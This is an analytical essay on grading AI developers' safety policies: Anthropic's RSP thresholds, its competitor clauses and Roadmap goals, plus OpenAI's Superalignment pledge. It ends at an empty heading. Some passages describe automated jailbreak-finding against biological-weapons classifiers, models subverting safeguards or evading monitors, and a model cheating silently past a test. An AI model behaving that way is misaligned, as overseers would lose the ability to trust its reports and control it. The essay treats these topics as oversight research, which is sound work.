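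By version 3.4, in July, a model could meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. For that, Anthropic must observe or expect

rate of progress ≥ 2 × the larger of A and B

where A is the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and B is the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

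Under the July version, AI tools that only offset a slowdown in progress don't meet the threshold. Suppose the best models used to gain 10 points a year on some index of capability. A shortage of chips would now cut this to 5, but AI tools keep it at 10. The tools have doubled the rate compared with what it would be without them, but the rate is no higher than before, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic says the threshold should mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace, and that a constant rate may stay constant.

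This is consistent with the threshold's purpose, but it leaves a gap. If the chip shortage in the example ended, progress could jump to 20 points a year almost at once, using tools the company already had. Anthropic would have to predict the jump for the word "expect" to trigger the duty in time.

The wording of this threshold also determines when much of the rest of the policy applies. A model that crosses it counts as "highly capable," which triggers the main commitments about competitors and can trigger a mandatory outside review if Anthropic has withheld important parts of its Risk Report. Any change that makes the threshold harder to reach postpones all of these duties, and the developer making the change is the one that would have to fulfill them. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to define, and the revisions may be sincere attempts to define it well. Someone judging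 compliance can still ask, for each revision, whether a model the company already had would have crossed the old threshold.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes the company's finding that its newest model had not crossed the threshold, in the section "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Where the policy depends on what the developer expects or finds plausible, outsiders can dispute the finding for a long time without being able to show a breach.

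Rewording a threshold can make it easier to reach in one respect and harder in another. In May 2026, version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The February text covered models that could significantly help a team make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new text lowers the bar for harm to weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19. But it seems to raise the bar for ability, because the model must now be able to stand in for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Whether the threshold is now easier or harder to reach overall depends on the model.

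### What Anthropic owes when rivals are ahead, level or behind

Appendix A of version 3.4 contains the commitments that depend on competitors. The first four rows of its table apply once Anthropic has a highly capable model. A competitor is relevant if it has such a model or soon will. The commitment that applies when Anthropic leads also covers the period just before it finishes the model.

| Situation | What Anthropic owes | Must it delay? |
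| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear lead, whatever rivals do about safety | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| No clear lead, and strong evidence that every relevant rival is careful | Risk reduction at least as good as theirs overall | Yes, until it matches them |
| No clear lead, and at least one relevant rival is careless | Its usual duties, plus board and Trust approval if comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision to go ahead | No |
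| No clear lead, and too little evidence about rivals | The same as with a careless rival | No |
| A rival has a significantly better safeguard at comparable cost (any model) | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic's commitment to match its rivals' caution applies only if there is strong evidence that every relevant rival is careful. A single company that is careless, or too secretive to provide that evidence, can therefore release Anthropic from the duty to delay. If there are four relevant rivals, and each independently has an 80% chance of providing the evidence, the chance that all four do is about 41%.

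The duty also takes stronger evidence to start than to end. It starts when Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but it ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rumour about a rival's unreleased model might therefore be enough to end it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgment.

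The most likely case may be a close race with at least one careless rival. Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model and two rivals are a few months behind. One publishes detailed evidence of strong safeguards and the other publishes almost nothing. Appendix A doesn't require Anthropic to wait, because it has no clear lead and lacks strong evidence that both rivals are careful. It still has to keep its ASL-3 protections and publish its Risk Reports.

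Who must approve the decision depends on the argument for it. Anthropic might argue that although AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, releasing one more would add little, which the policy calls marginal risk analysis. If the decision rests even partly on this analysis, the Risk Report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its rivals', explain the benefits of going ahead, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the analysis plays a major role, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. If the company argues instead that its own safeguards keep the risk low, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the report themselves.

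Board and Trust approval is a check because either body can refuse. But approval is required only when management's case relies on an argument about competitors, which gives management a reason to argue that risk is low instead, even when the argument about competitors is more honest. Anyone judging compliance should look at how much of the case would still hold if every mention of competitors were removed. If very little would, the board and the Trust should have voted.

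### Exit clauses at other companies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an exit clause closer to Anthropic's 2024 one. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These terms are stricter than Anthropic's terms for a race with a careless rival. They set a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, though a low one if the rival has almost none, and they let outsiders know when OpenAI used the clause.

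The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser condition. The company presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It doesn't specify how many developers would have to do so, how similar their safeguards would have to be, or what it would do if they refused, so an outsider would struggle to show that it had misused this exit clause.

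Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, builds the comparison with competitors into its capability threshold. Meta committed to stop development if a model would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios and Meta couldn't reduce the risk enough. If a rival had already released a model that could do the same thing, Meta could argue that its own model's contribution was no longer unique. A reader looking only for a clause about competitors would miss this condition.

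xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 is useful for a different reason. The company set a numerical condition for releasing a model, which was that it should answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted requests in a test, such as requests for help with weapons. An outsider with the test could check this more easily than anything in Anthropic's Appendix A. But a model that passes could still give dangerous answers to requests that aren't in the test, so a condition can be very clear and still not ask for enough.

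### Whether the new text is more honest

Version 3.0 has serious critics. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduced a list of complaints by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied with a list of choices that had disadvantaged the company, including delaying its model Mythos and aggressively filtering requests about biology. His reply is good evidence of how Anthropic has behaved, but it doesn't address the complaint that the company abandoned those commitments.

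GovAI's analysts were rather negative about the new version at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three options once it doubted that it would pause alone. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to claim that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. Karnofsky makes much the same case, and he agrees that the move away from implied unilateral pauses was the new version's biggest change.

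GovAI is right that a developer shouldn't keep a written promise it doesn't intend to carry out. But dropping the promise removes only part of the temptation, since Anthropic can still go ahead by arguing that its models add little to the risk from everyone else's. GovAI also faults Anthropic for letting people believe the old pledge was firmer than it was. The escape clause made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle, and Anthropic didn't correct the many readers who thought otherwise. In judgments of compliance, a developer's failure to correct a common misreading therefore counts against it, even if a footnote supports the developer's reading.

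Anthropic could also have adopted something between an absolute pledge and the text it chose. GovAI suggested that the company could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required board approval for any model above a set capability level. Neither commitment would have depended on what competitors did, and both would have been much less of a burden than a pause.

Anthropic's leaders have also made promises outside the policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and said he believed AI can be built safely. He added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This sounds firmer than anything in Appendix A because it has no exception for competitors. But the condition is a change in the company's beliefs, and the sentence doesn't specify what evidence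 would change them or who would decide. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz saw no explanation of why Amodei thought Anthropic would notice if it couldn't build AI safely and would then stop.

Anthropic did slow down that month. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that it had moved the early training of its next model from November to January, which gave it six more weeks to make staffing and technical changes. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Amodei called the training delay a proactive step and said that no particular safety or security risk had prompted it. Outsiders can treat the delay as evidence that Anthropic is willing to accept the drawbacks of waiting, but not as a commitment to wait next time.

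## How to set dated safety goals and grade them

A dated goal can be hard to grade if it doesn't specify what counts as meeting it. Suppose a company promises "stronger monitoring by 1 January". On 2 January it can point to whatever it has added since making the promise and call the goal met, and nobody can show that it's wrong.

### What makes a goal gradable

A grader needs a test that the developer set before it knew the result. Anthropic's red-teaming goal had one. The company runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and it undertook to build an internal method that would find them at least as well as all the participants combined. Another of its goals is "moving toward" an "eyes on everything" state for its internal AI development by 1 January 2027, but almost any new log file would count as movement. The description under that goal is more useful to a grader. In it,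 Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical development activities and to have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. A grader should check whether the records cover all of those activities.

The date has to be a particular day. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a post from 5 November 2026 in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the company's speed of progress and its standing against the RSP. Nobody can say exactly when that report becomes late. A grader also needs to know when the developer set the goal, since a three-month delay is more serious for a goal set six weeks ahead than for one set two years ahead.

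A stated confidence shows how ambitious the developer thought the goal was. Over enough goals, it also shows how well the developer can predict its own work. Anthropic uses phrases such as "highly confident" and "moderate confidence", but percentages would be better because outsiders can't calculate odds from a phrase. Suppose a company gives each of ten unrelated goals a 90% chance and meets only six. If its estimates were accurate, a result that bad would happen only about once in 80 times.

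Graders also need the old versions. The Roadmap has a dated log of changes, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* archives former goals with their original targets. Even this record has a small gap. A June 2026 copy of the Roadmap listed 15 September as the deadline for one security project, although the log on the same page gave 30 September. Anthropic corrected the error on 29 July and logged the correction, but the archived version from May has the corrected date, not the one readers saw. Someone who had saved the June page and missed the log entry might have accused Anthropic of quietly giving itself two more weeks. Outsiders' notes are a useful backup. Zvi listed most of the original target dates when he reviewed the first Roadmap, and they match Anthropic's.

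The developer should give a reason for every change, and the reason should be specific enough that it could turn out to be false. "We moved the staff to another project" is better than "Priorities changed" because the other project should then speed up, which a grader can check.

Some goals have a test and a date but are very easy to meet. Anthropic's goal is to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal on how governments could target the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to, so it would miss the goal only if it published neither. That may be fair for a question the company hasn't settled, but meeting the goal would be weak evidence of progress.

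### Anthropic's record

Anthropic introduced the Roadmap in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its RSP. The goals aren't hard commitments, so missing one doesn't break a promise, but Anthropic has made a firmer commitment to report on them. In the RSP, it says it will provide updates on whether it achieves the goals, and that its Risk Reports will cover changes to the Roadmap and any goals it failed to meet.

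By 19 October 2026 Anthropic had closed seven goals, counting its two security projects separately from the earlier goal of launching them.

| Goal | Date set | Original target | Confidence | Changes | Outcome | Who judged, and what the public can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch "moonshot" security projects | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Apr 2026 | High | None | Two projects begun by 2 Apr | Anthropic; descriptions of both projects |
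| Data-retention report | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Apr 2026 | High | None | Finished 29 Mar; no successor goal | Anthropic; the report is internal |
| Roadmap for policymakers | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Jul 2026 | None given | None | Anthropic declared it met on 8 Jul | Anthropic; the full document |
| Mock secure environment, Phase 1 | 2 Apr 2026 | 15 May 2026 | None given | Moved to 30 Sep | "Broadly achieved" | Anthropic; a short summary |
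| Provable inference prototype | 2 Apr 2026 | 30 Sep 2026 | None given | Renamed | Achieved | Anthropic; a summary and a research post |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Oct 2026 | High or moderate, depending on the part | One deadline reworded | Retired 19 Oct | Anthropic; system cards and Risk Reports |
| Internal red-teaming | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | Moderate | None | Finished 6 Oct | Anthropic; a summary, with a longer post promised |

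Going by Anthropic's own account, this is a good record, though the first two goals were easy. The company gave itself 41 days to choose and start between one and three projects, and the same time to write an internal report. The policymaker goal was to develop and share "ambitious" proposals, and the company met it with its Advanced AI Framework, dated June 2026. The framework proposes legal duties for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone can read the document, but whether it is ambitious is a matter of opinion.

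### Red-teaming: finished 87 days early

Anthropic built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the bug bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026. Both targeted the company's biological-weapons classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous help. Anthropic compared the system's result with the best human submission on eight questions for each of three generations of classifier. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

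Anthropic had chosen this kind of comparison in February, before those bounties began, and the best human entry is harder to beat than an average one. The 24 comparisons aren't independent, because the same questions recur. But even if we count only the eight questions, a system that was just as good as the best human would come out ahead on all eight only about once in 256 tries.

The published result still doesn't quite match the goal. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, while the result covers only the biological classifiers. The goal also called for a comparison with the participants' combined findings. If 50 people each find a different mediocre jailbreak, a system that finds one excellent jailbreak beats each of them but misses most of what they found. Anthropic did make the combined comparison, judging its findings "more substantial in aggregate", but didn't explain in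 its summary how it weighed variety against quality. A grader should check the promised post for who scored the submissions, whether they knew which ones came from the system, and whether the system had learned from earlier bounty entries.

Meeting this goal also doesn't mean that Anthropic's safeguards work. In the if-then commitment that Karnofsky described, a safeguard passes only if the red team can't break it, whereas Anthropic met this goal by building a better attacker. That attacker should help Anthropic find weaknesses sooner, but to judge whether the classifiers are strong enough, a grader has to look at what the company fixed afterwards.

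### The mock secure environment: a slip of 138 days

One of the two moonshot projects was a small-scale imitation of Anthropic's main systems and working methods under extreme security, with isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical controls. On 2 April 2026, the company promised to finish Phase 1 by 15 May. This phase consisted of an inventory of the components the project would need and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On 5 May, the company moved the deadline to 30 September.

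Slippage is the time between a goal's original target date and its revised or actual completion date:

original allowance, 2 April to 15 May = 43 days

revised allowance, 2 April to 30 September = 181 days

slippage = 181 − 43 = 138 days

The revised schedule was more than four times as long as the original one. How much this matters depends partly on how quickly the models improve in the meantime. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic put the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can do at roughly four months, or about 122 days. Over the slip, that length would grow by a factor of

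2^(138 ÷ 122) ≈ 2.2

At that rate, if a model could do eight-hour tasks on the original deadline, its successor could do tasks longer than 17 hours on the new one.

METR's estimate for Anthropic's own models is similar. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the models' benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that pace, 138 days bring as much progress as 262 days did before. METR's uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8 times puts the equivalent between 207 and 386 days.

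These figures are only an illustration. Task length doesn't measure danger, and a late inventory doesn't by itself expose anyone to theft. But the calculation shows why a grader shouldn't treat a four-month delay the same way in every field.

The time left before a safeguard becomes necessary may be a better measure. The Roadmap treats early 2027 as the earliest plausible time for largely automated research. Counted to 1 January 2027, the time left to act on the findings fell from 231 days under the original deadline to 93 under the new one.

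Anthropic said it made the change because it wanted the same resources for "Leveling up across the board", a broad set of ordinary security improvements that it thought would do more good. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. The company may have moved people from a speculative project to an urgent one and explained this ten days before the deadline, or it may have been going to miss the deadline and needed a respectable reason. Anthropic left the target for the other goal at 1 July 2027 and promised only "significant progress". To decide between the two readings, a grader would want to know how many of the improvements Anthropic had planned in April to finish by September, and how many it had finished by then.

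Some evidence supports the innocent reading. In February, Anthropic wanted each project to produce a working answer to its main questions within six months. Six months from 2 April is 2 October, so the new date was still just within the original limit. By October the company, which had been very doubtful about isolated networks, also planned to run some of its finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". The project seems to have changed the company's mind, which is a good sign that real work took place.

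Anthropic then announced that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to measure the cost to productivity, made an inventory of the controls it needed, and begun putting some of them into production. It had not focused on the physical security controls "in favor of other work". Phase 1 strictly required only the inventory and the analysis, so the prototypes went beyond it, and the lack of focus on physical controls may not count as a failure. But Anthropic gave no cost figures or timelines, and outsiders can't tell how thorough the analysis was.

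The archive lists the project only as "Completed", and the Roadmap no longer includes it. On the same day, Anthropic added the physical security of its data centres to the Leveling up goal, which is due in July 2027. That work is related to physical controls for a research environment, but not the same. A careful grader would mark Phase 1 as met in substance, but late, and the physical part as unfinished.

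### Claude's Constitution: retired after the deadline

Claude's Constitution is the public document in which Anthropic explains how it wants its Claude models to behave. The goal due on 1 October 2026 had several parts, which is a reason to grade them separately.

| Part | Confidence | Anthropic's account in October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the public text up to date | Moderate | Done |
| Check a sample of training data and rewards against the text | Moderate | Tried, then stopped as a routine check |
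| Use interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) in alignment assessments | Moderate | Done, with findings in all recent system cards |
| Thoroughly red-team the arguments that the models are aligned | High | Done less extensively than intended |

Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after the target date, while it reconsidered which goals are most effective for alignment. It did not call the goal met or missed. By its own account, two parts were done, one fell short, and it had abandoned the routine version of the other. The part that fell short was red-teaming, in which the company had been highly confident if red-teaming counts among the "non-interpretability parts" of the goal. Interpretability, where it had been less confident, seems to have gone better.

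The abandoned check was meant to find training data that plainly conflicted with the Constitution. Anthropic stopped running it routinely because it "surfaced nothing beyond what our existing review processes were already catching", and a later run on another sample flagged nothing. The check may have been redundant and staff time better spent elsewhere. Or Anthropic may have been under pressure to train quickly and dropped a check that might one day have slowed it down.

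A check may find no conflicts because the data are clean or because the check is poor. Anthropic could test the check by planting a few hundred known conflicts in a sample and counting how many it found. If it found 95% of them, a clean result would be some evidence that the data are clean. The check also has to read enough examples. If one training example in 10,000 has a serious conflict and the check reads 1,000 examples, even a perfect check has about a 90% chance of finding nothing.

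Anthropic may need the check again anyway. In the RSP, its plans for automated AI research include searching its development records for training processes or data that are inconsistent with the Constitution. This search is part of the "eyes on everything" plan, whose Roadmap goal is due on 1 January 2027. If the new system covers training data, retiring the old check was probably routine cleanup. Otherwise, Anthropic will have dropped a protection that it still lists among its plans.

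Anthropic had also reworded one deadline in July. It originally planned to update the public Constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". The 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the new text, whether inside or outside the company. If it rewrote the text on 1 March and deployed the first model trained on it on 1 July, the deadline would move from 30 May to 29 September. Anthropic called the change a clarification, which is defensible because a draft affects nobody until a model trained on it is deployed. But Anthropic may have changed the deadline because it was about to miss it. The dates of its internal drafts would settle this. The change is suspicious only if Anthropic had already adopted a relevant update by 11 April, 90 days before the rewording, and still hadn't published it.

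### Data retention: a finished report and no new goal

Some of Anthropic's customers have "zero data retention", which means the company doesn't keep their conversations. This protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic promised an internal report by 1 April 2026 on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards. It finished the report on 29 March, and on 5 May it announced that it wouldn't set a new goal on the subject.

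Anthropic met this goal as worded in the details but not as worded in the summary. In the summary, it said it would complete the analysis "and set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals based on it". In the details, it said that within six weeks of the report it would either publish a new goal or announce that it wasn't doing so. Graders should normally use the more specific wording, but a developer that wants credit for an ambitious summary shouldn't add an exception in the details.

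Anthropic explained that it had begun a major project to improve retention for certain future models and that other internal processes would keep the work moving. Perhaps a public deadline would have added nothing to a project that already had support, or perhaps Anthropic was avoiding a public commitment to changes that the report recommended and customers would dislike. Without seeing the report, a grader could check whether Anthropic published the explanation it said it would and whether the retention terms changed for the models concerned.

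It is also odd to drop the public date for this particular work. Anthropic says the Roadmap exists to force through projects that involve many departments and conflict with commercial priorities. Telling customers that their data will no longer be deleted immediately is a very good example of such a project.

### Changes that can make a goal easier

Anthropic renamed its other moonshot project from "provable inference" to "inference verification", saying that the old name was too narrow because there are several ways to get high assurance. The project aims to show that a model's output really came from a particular set of weights, so that nobody can secretly swap in an altered model. The prototype should be judged on whether it would catch a competent attacker who had altered the weights, though a sceptic might say that the new name sets an easier goal, because checking is easier than proving.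 Anthropic reports that a related measure, signing the internal traffic of model outputs, has so far caught one harmless glitch. Outsiders have more information about this project than about the mock environment, because Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page links to a research post about it.

Adding items to a goal can also make it easier to meet. Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of the improvements on its Leveling up list. In October it added data-centre security and platform security, saying that both matter more as it builds its own data centres. That is a good reason, and both look like serious work. But if a company has finished 12 of 20 items (60%) and adds five that it has almost finished, it will soon have finished 17 of 25 (68%) without further work on the original list. A grader can avoid this problem by scoring the original items separately from the additions. It would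 also help to know in advance whether a strong majority means 60% or 90%.

### Self-grading and redactions

Anthropic wrote the tests for all seven closed goals and judged the results itself. Its reports admit some shortcomings, such as the missing physical controls and the limited red-teaming. These admissions make the rest of the record more believable because Anthropic could have left them out, but the company alone chose which shortcomings to mention.

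An outside reviewer and a developer can draw different conclusions from similar evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A similar review could cover the Roadmap, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of any section of a Risk Report, and one section must address Roadmap changes and missed goals.

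The public also can't see the whole Roadmap. Anthropic removes some material to protect its intellectual property and to avoid helping attackers, though all full-time employees, the board and the Trust receive the full text. Secrecy is reasonable for a list of security weaknesses, but a developer could meet every public goal and still miss several redacted ones. Publishing the number of redacted goals, and how many it had met, on time or late, would reveal very little. The trustees could confirm the count. They already contribute a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's annual assessment of its own progress.

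### The goals still open

Five goals were open on 24 November 2026. Anthropic's proposal on embedded evaluators was due on 15 December. These evaluators are independent experts who work inside a developer with unusually deep access. Automated investigation of attacks and "eyes on everything" were due on 1 January 2027, the framework on the pace of development on 15 January, and "Leveling up" on 1 July.

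The December goal is easy to grade. Anthropic has to publish a proposal on how governments can support deeper access for independent evaluators, and the proposal has to cover how evaluators are funded, what access they need and what protects their independence. Anthropic can't meet the goal by explaining why it didn't publish one. In his November essay, Amodei outlined possible legislation that includes embedded evaluators and a slower pace of development, which overlaps with both policy goals. If Anthropic counts that essay towards the December goal, a grader should check that it covers all three topics in enough detail for a legislator to use.

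None of the five goals is specifically about alignment. When Anthropic retired the Constitution goal, it kept its plan to update the public text but set no new dated target in that area. Just 22 days later, on 10 November, the company announced in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its expectations for future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done.

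In the Roadmap, Anthropic anticipated that such automation might come as soon as early 2027 and expected to have accomplished most of its goals by then. Of the eight public goals it set in February, it had completed four by 10 November, retired one and left three open. The finding concerned future models, so Anthropic can fairly argue that such automation hasn't quite arrived. But its goals have fixed dates, and a developer can keep to its schedule and still be late if models improve faster than it expected. A dated goal should therefore also have a rule for bringing the date forward. Zvi raised a more basic objection in the spring, that the safeguards planned for automated research didn't address its central danger, a very rapid gain in capabilities. The new policy goal on pace partly addresses this, but publishing a framework for governments doesn't limit the speed of Anthropic's own work.

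Anthropic hopes that other developers will publish similar goals. The conditions in the OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta frameworks discussed earlier depend on capabilities and competitors, so none has a known due date. OpenAI does aim to build an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment. This is a research goal, not a safety standard, although OpenAI expects the system to help with alignment. Meeting it would make strong safeguards more urgent, and a grader could reasonably ask OpenAI which safeguards it plans to have in place by then.

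## How to judge progress on an unsolved technical problem

Any competent company can finish an inventory of security equipment if it assigns enough people. Nobody knows how many people it would take to guarantee that a very capable model does what its developer intends, so a deadline for that is partly a guess. A company can miss the deadline despite working hard on the problem, or publish many papers without caring much whether anyone solves it.

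A judge can weigh a piece of evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the company were serious than if it were not. Suppose serious companies miss a very hard four-year goal 80% of the time and unserious ones miss it 98% of the time. A judge who thought a company was 50% likely to be serious should still put the chance at about 45% after a miss. A blog post about the research is even weaker evidence, because nearly every company would publish one. Evidence is strong when a company with no progress to report would struggle to produce it.

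### Six kinds of evidence, weakest first

Spending is the weakest evidence of progress. It shows that a company has paid for an attempt, but companies can spend heavily on approaches that will never work. Spending figures are also easy to inflate. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company can record the same work as either safety or product development. Delaying development is harder to fake than a budget. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (RL), a type of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, while it validated its safeguards.

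Published research is somewhat better evidence because other people can check the reasoning. But the company chooses what to publish, and a result on one model may not hold for a stronger one, so counting papers isn't enough. Anthropic once deliberately tried to train misaligned models, which behave in ways their developer doesn't want. It found that small changes to its normal training didn't readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, warns that these experiments used much less capable models, which significantly limited the company's confidence that the finding would carry over.

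Disclosing a negative result usually harms a company's reputation somewhat, which makes the disclosure more believable than an announcement of success. Anthropic admitted in the same report that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and that this level of rigour wouldn't be good enough for more capable models. It hadn't measured how well it screened training tasks for flaws, and it knew that some flawed tasks had got through. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) similarly described failures during internal use of a long-running model that the company's existing tests hadn't captured.

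Admissions can also be weak evidence of candor. A company might admit small failures so that readers trust it about large ones, or admit something that journalists were about to report. An admission is stronger evidence if the company then does something inconvenient about it. OpenAI, for example, paused access to the long-running model and built new tests from the failures before restoring limited access.

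The first kind of evidence that bears mainly on progress, rather than effort, is a good result on a test that the company set in advance. Anthropic's early finish on its red-teaming goal was fairly convincing for this reason. But a company can keep trying until it passes. If a useless method has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that tries 20 unrelated useless methods has about a 64% chance of at least one pass. The company should publish the number of attempts and keep some test questions hidden from its own researchers until the end. The test can also measure the wrong thing. If it measures cheating by how often a model admits to it, a model that cheats silently will score very well.

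When outsiders repeat the work with data they collect themselves, the result no longer depends on the developer. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is putting a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, whether strong tests bring out subversion, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. In the first stage, Apollo will work with selected models and training records. If a developer selects the ones with the fewest problems, an outsider can reproduce every number and still be wrong about the rest. Apollo plans to publish the questions it couldn't assess, which should help readers see where such gaps might be.

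The strongest evidence is a safety case that skilled critics have tried and failed to refute. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) starts from the long use of safety cases in safety-critical industries. A good safety case includes the other kinds of evidence and the assumptions that connect them to the conclusion, so critics know what to attack.

How strongly surviving criticism supports a case depends on the critics. Suppose a case has a fatal flaw and each of three critics has a 50% chance of finding it. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 12.5%. If they use the same methods and tend to miss the same things, it could be close to 50%. A company that wants its case to survive can choose friendly critics, give them only a week, or withhold the data they need.

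### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI admitted that success wasn't guaranteed, but it promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

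OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured "to date" in July 2023, which could be a small share of what it used later. If a company had secured 100 units by then and used 2,000 over the next four years, the pledge would come to 20 units, or 1% of what it used. The pledge also had no schedule. OpenAI could have provided a quarter of the compute each year or nearly all of it in the last year, so nobody could prove a breach early on.

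In December 2023 the team published an experiment on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. It used a GPT-2-level model to supervise GPT-4, and the resulting model performed at close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. The result is interesting, but it concerns a small version of the problem and is little evidence of whether four years would have been enough to solve the full one.

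Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing chips and had never given it anything close to the promised share.

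Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the pledge that August. In a post reproduced in Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* (2024), he wrote that "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". The original pledge, however, gave a fixed amount of compute to a new effort on one research problem, while the new one could include filtering, monitoring and any other safety work. The new 20% may be taken from a much larger base, but OpenAI could also count many more kinds of work towards it. Windows Central also summarised "at least 20%" as "up to 20%", which would make the minimum a maximum.

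In September 2026, OpenAI gave another figure, saying that it was moving 5 to 10% of its compute to safety. Readers need to know the starting share to interpret this. If a company already spends 20% of its compute on safety, the move brings the total to 25 to 30%, but if it starts at 2%, the total is only 7 to 12%, well below the 2024 promise. In absolute terms, either total could be far more than the original pledge, because OpenAI has much more compute than it did in 2023.

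What the compute is used for also matters. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* corrected a misreading of another 20% figure from 2026. OpenAI had estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors (running a model to produce outputs), not that it would give a fifth of its chips or staff to alignment. Suppose a company uses 40 of every 100 units of compute on monitored inference. Monitoring adds 8 units, which is about 7% of the new total of 108. The company could truthfully say it uses about 7% of its compute on safety without running any new alignment experiments.

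OpenAI's four-year deadline for Superalignment doesn't arrive until July 2027, so strictly speaking the company hasn't missed it. The better criticism concerns the promised compute, which was within OpenAI's control. If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI was refusing the team's requests for compute while still far short of the promised total, and the difficulty of the research doesn't excuse that. The company could have settled the matter by publishing the promised total in chip-hours, a quarterly schedule and the amount the team actually used.

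### Interpretability by 2027

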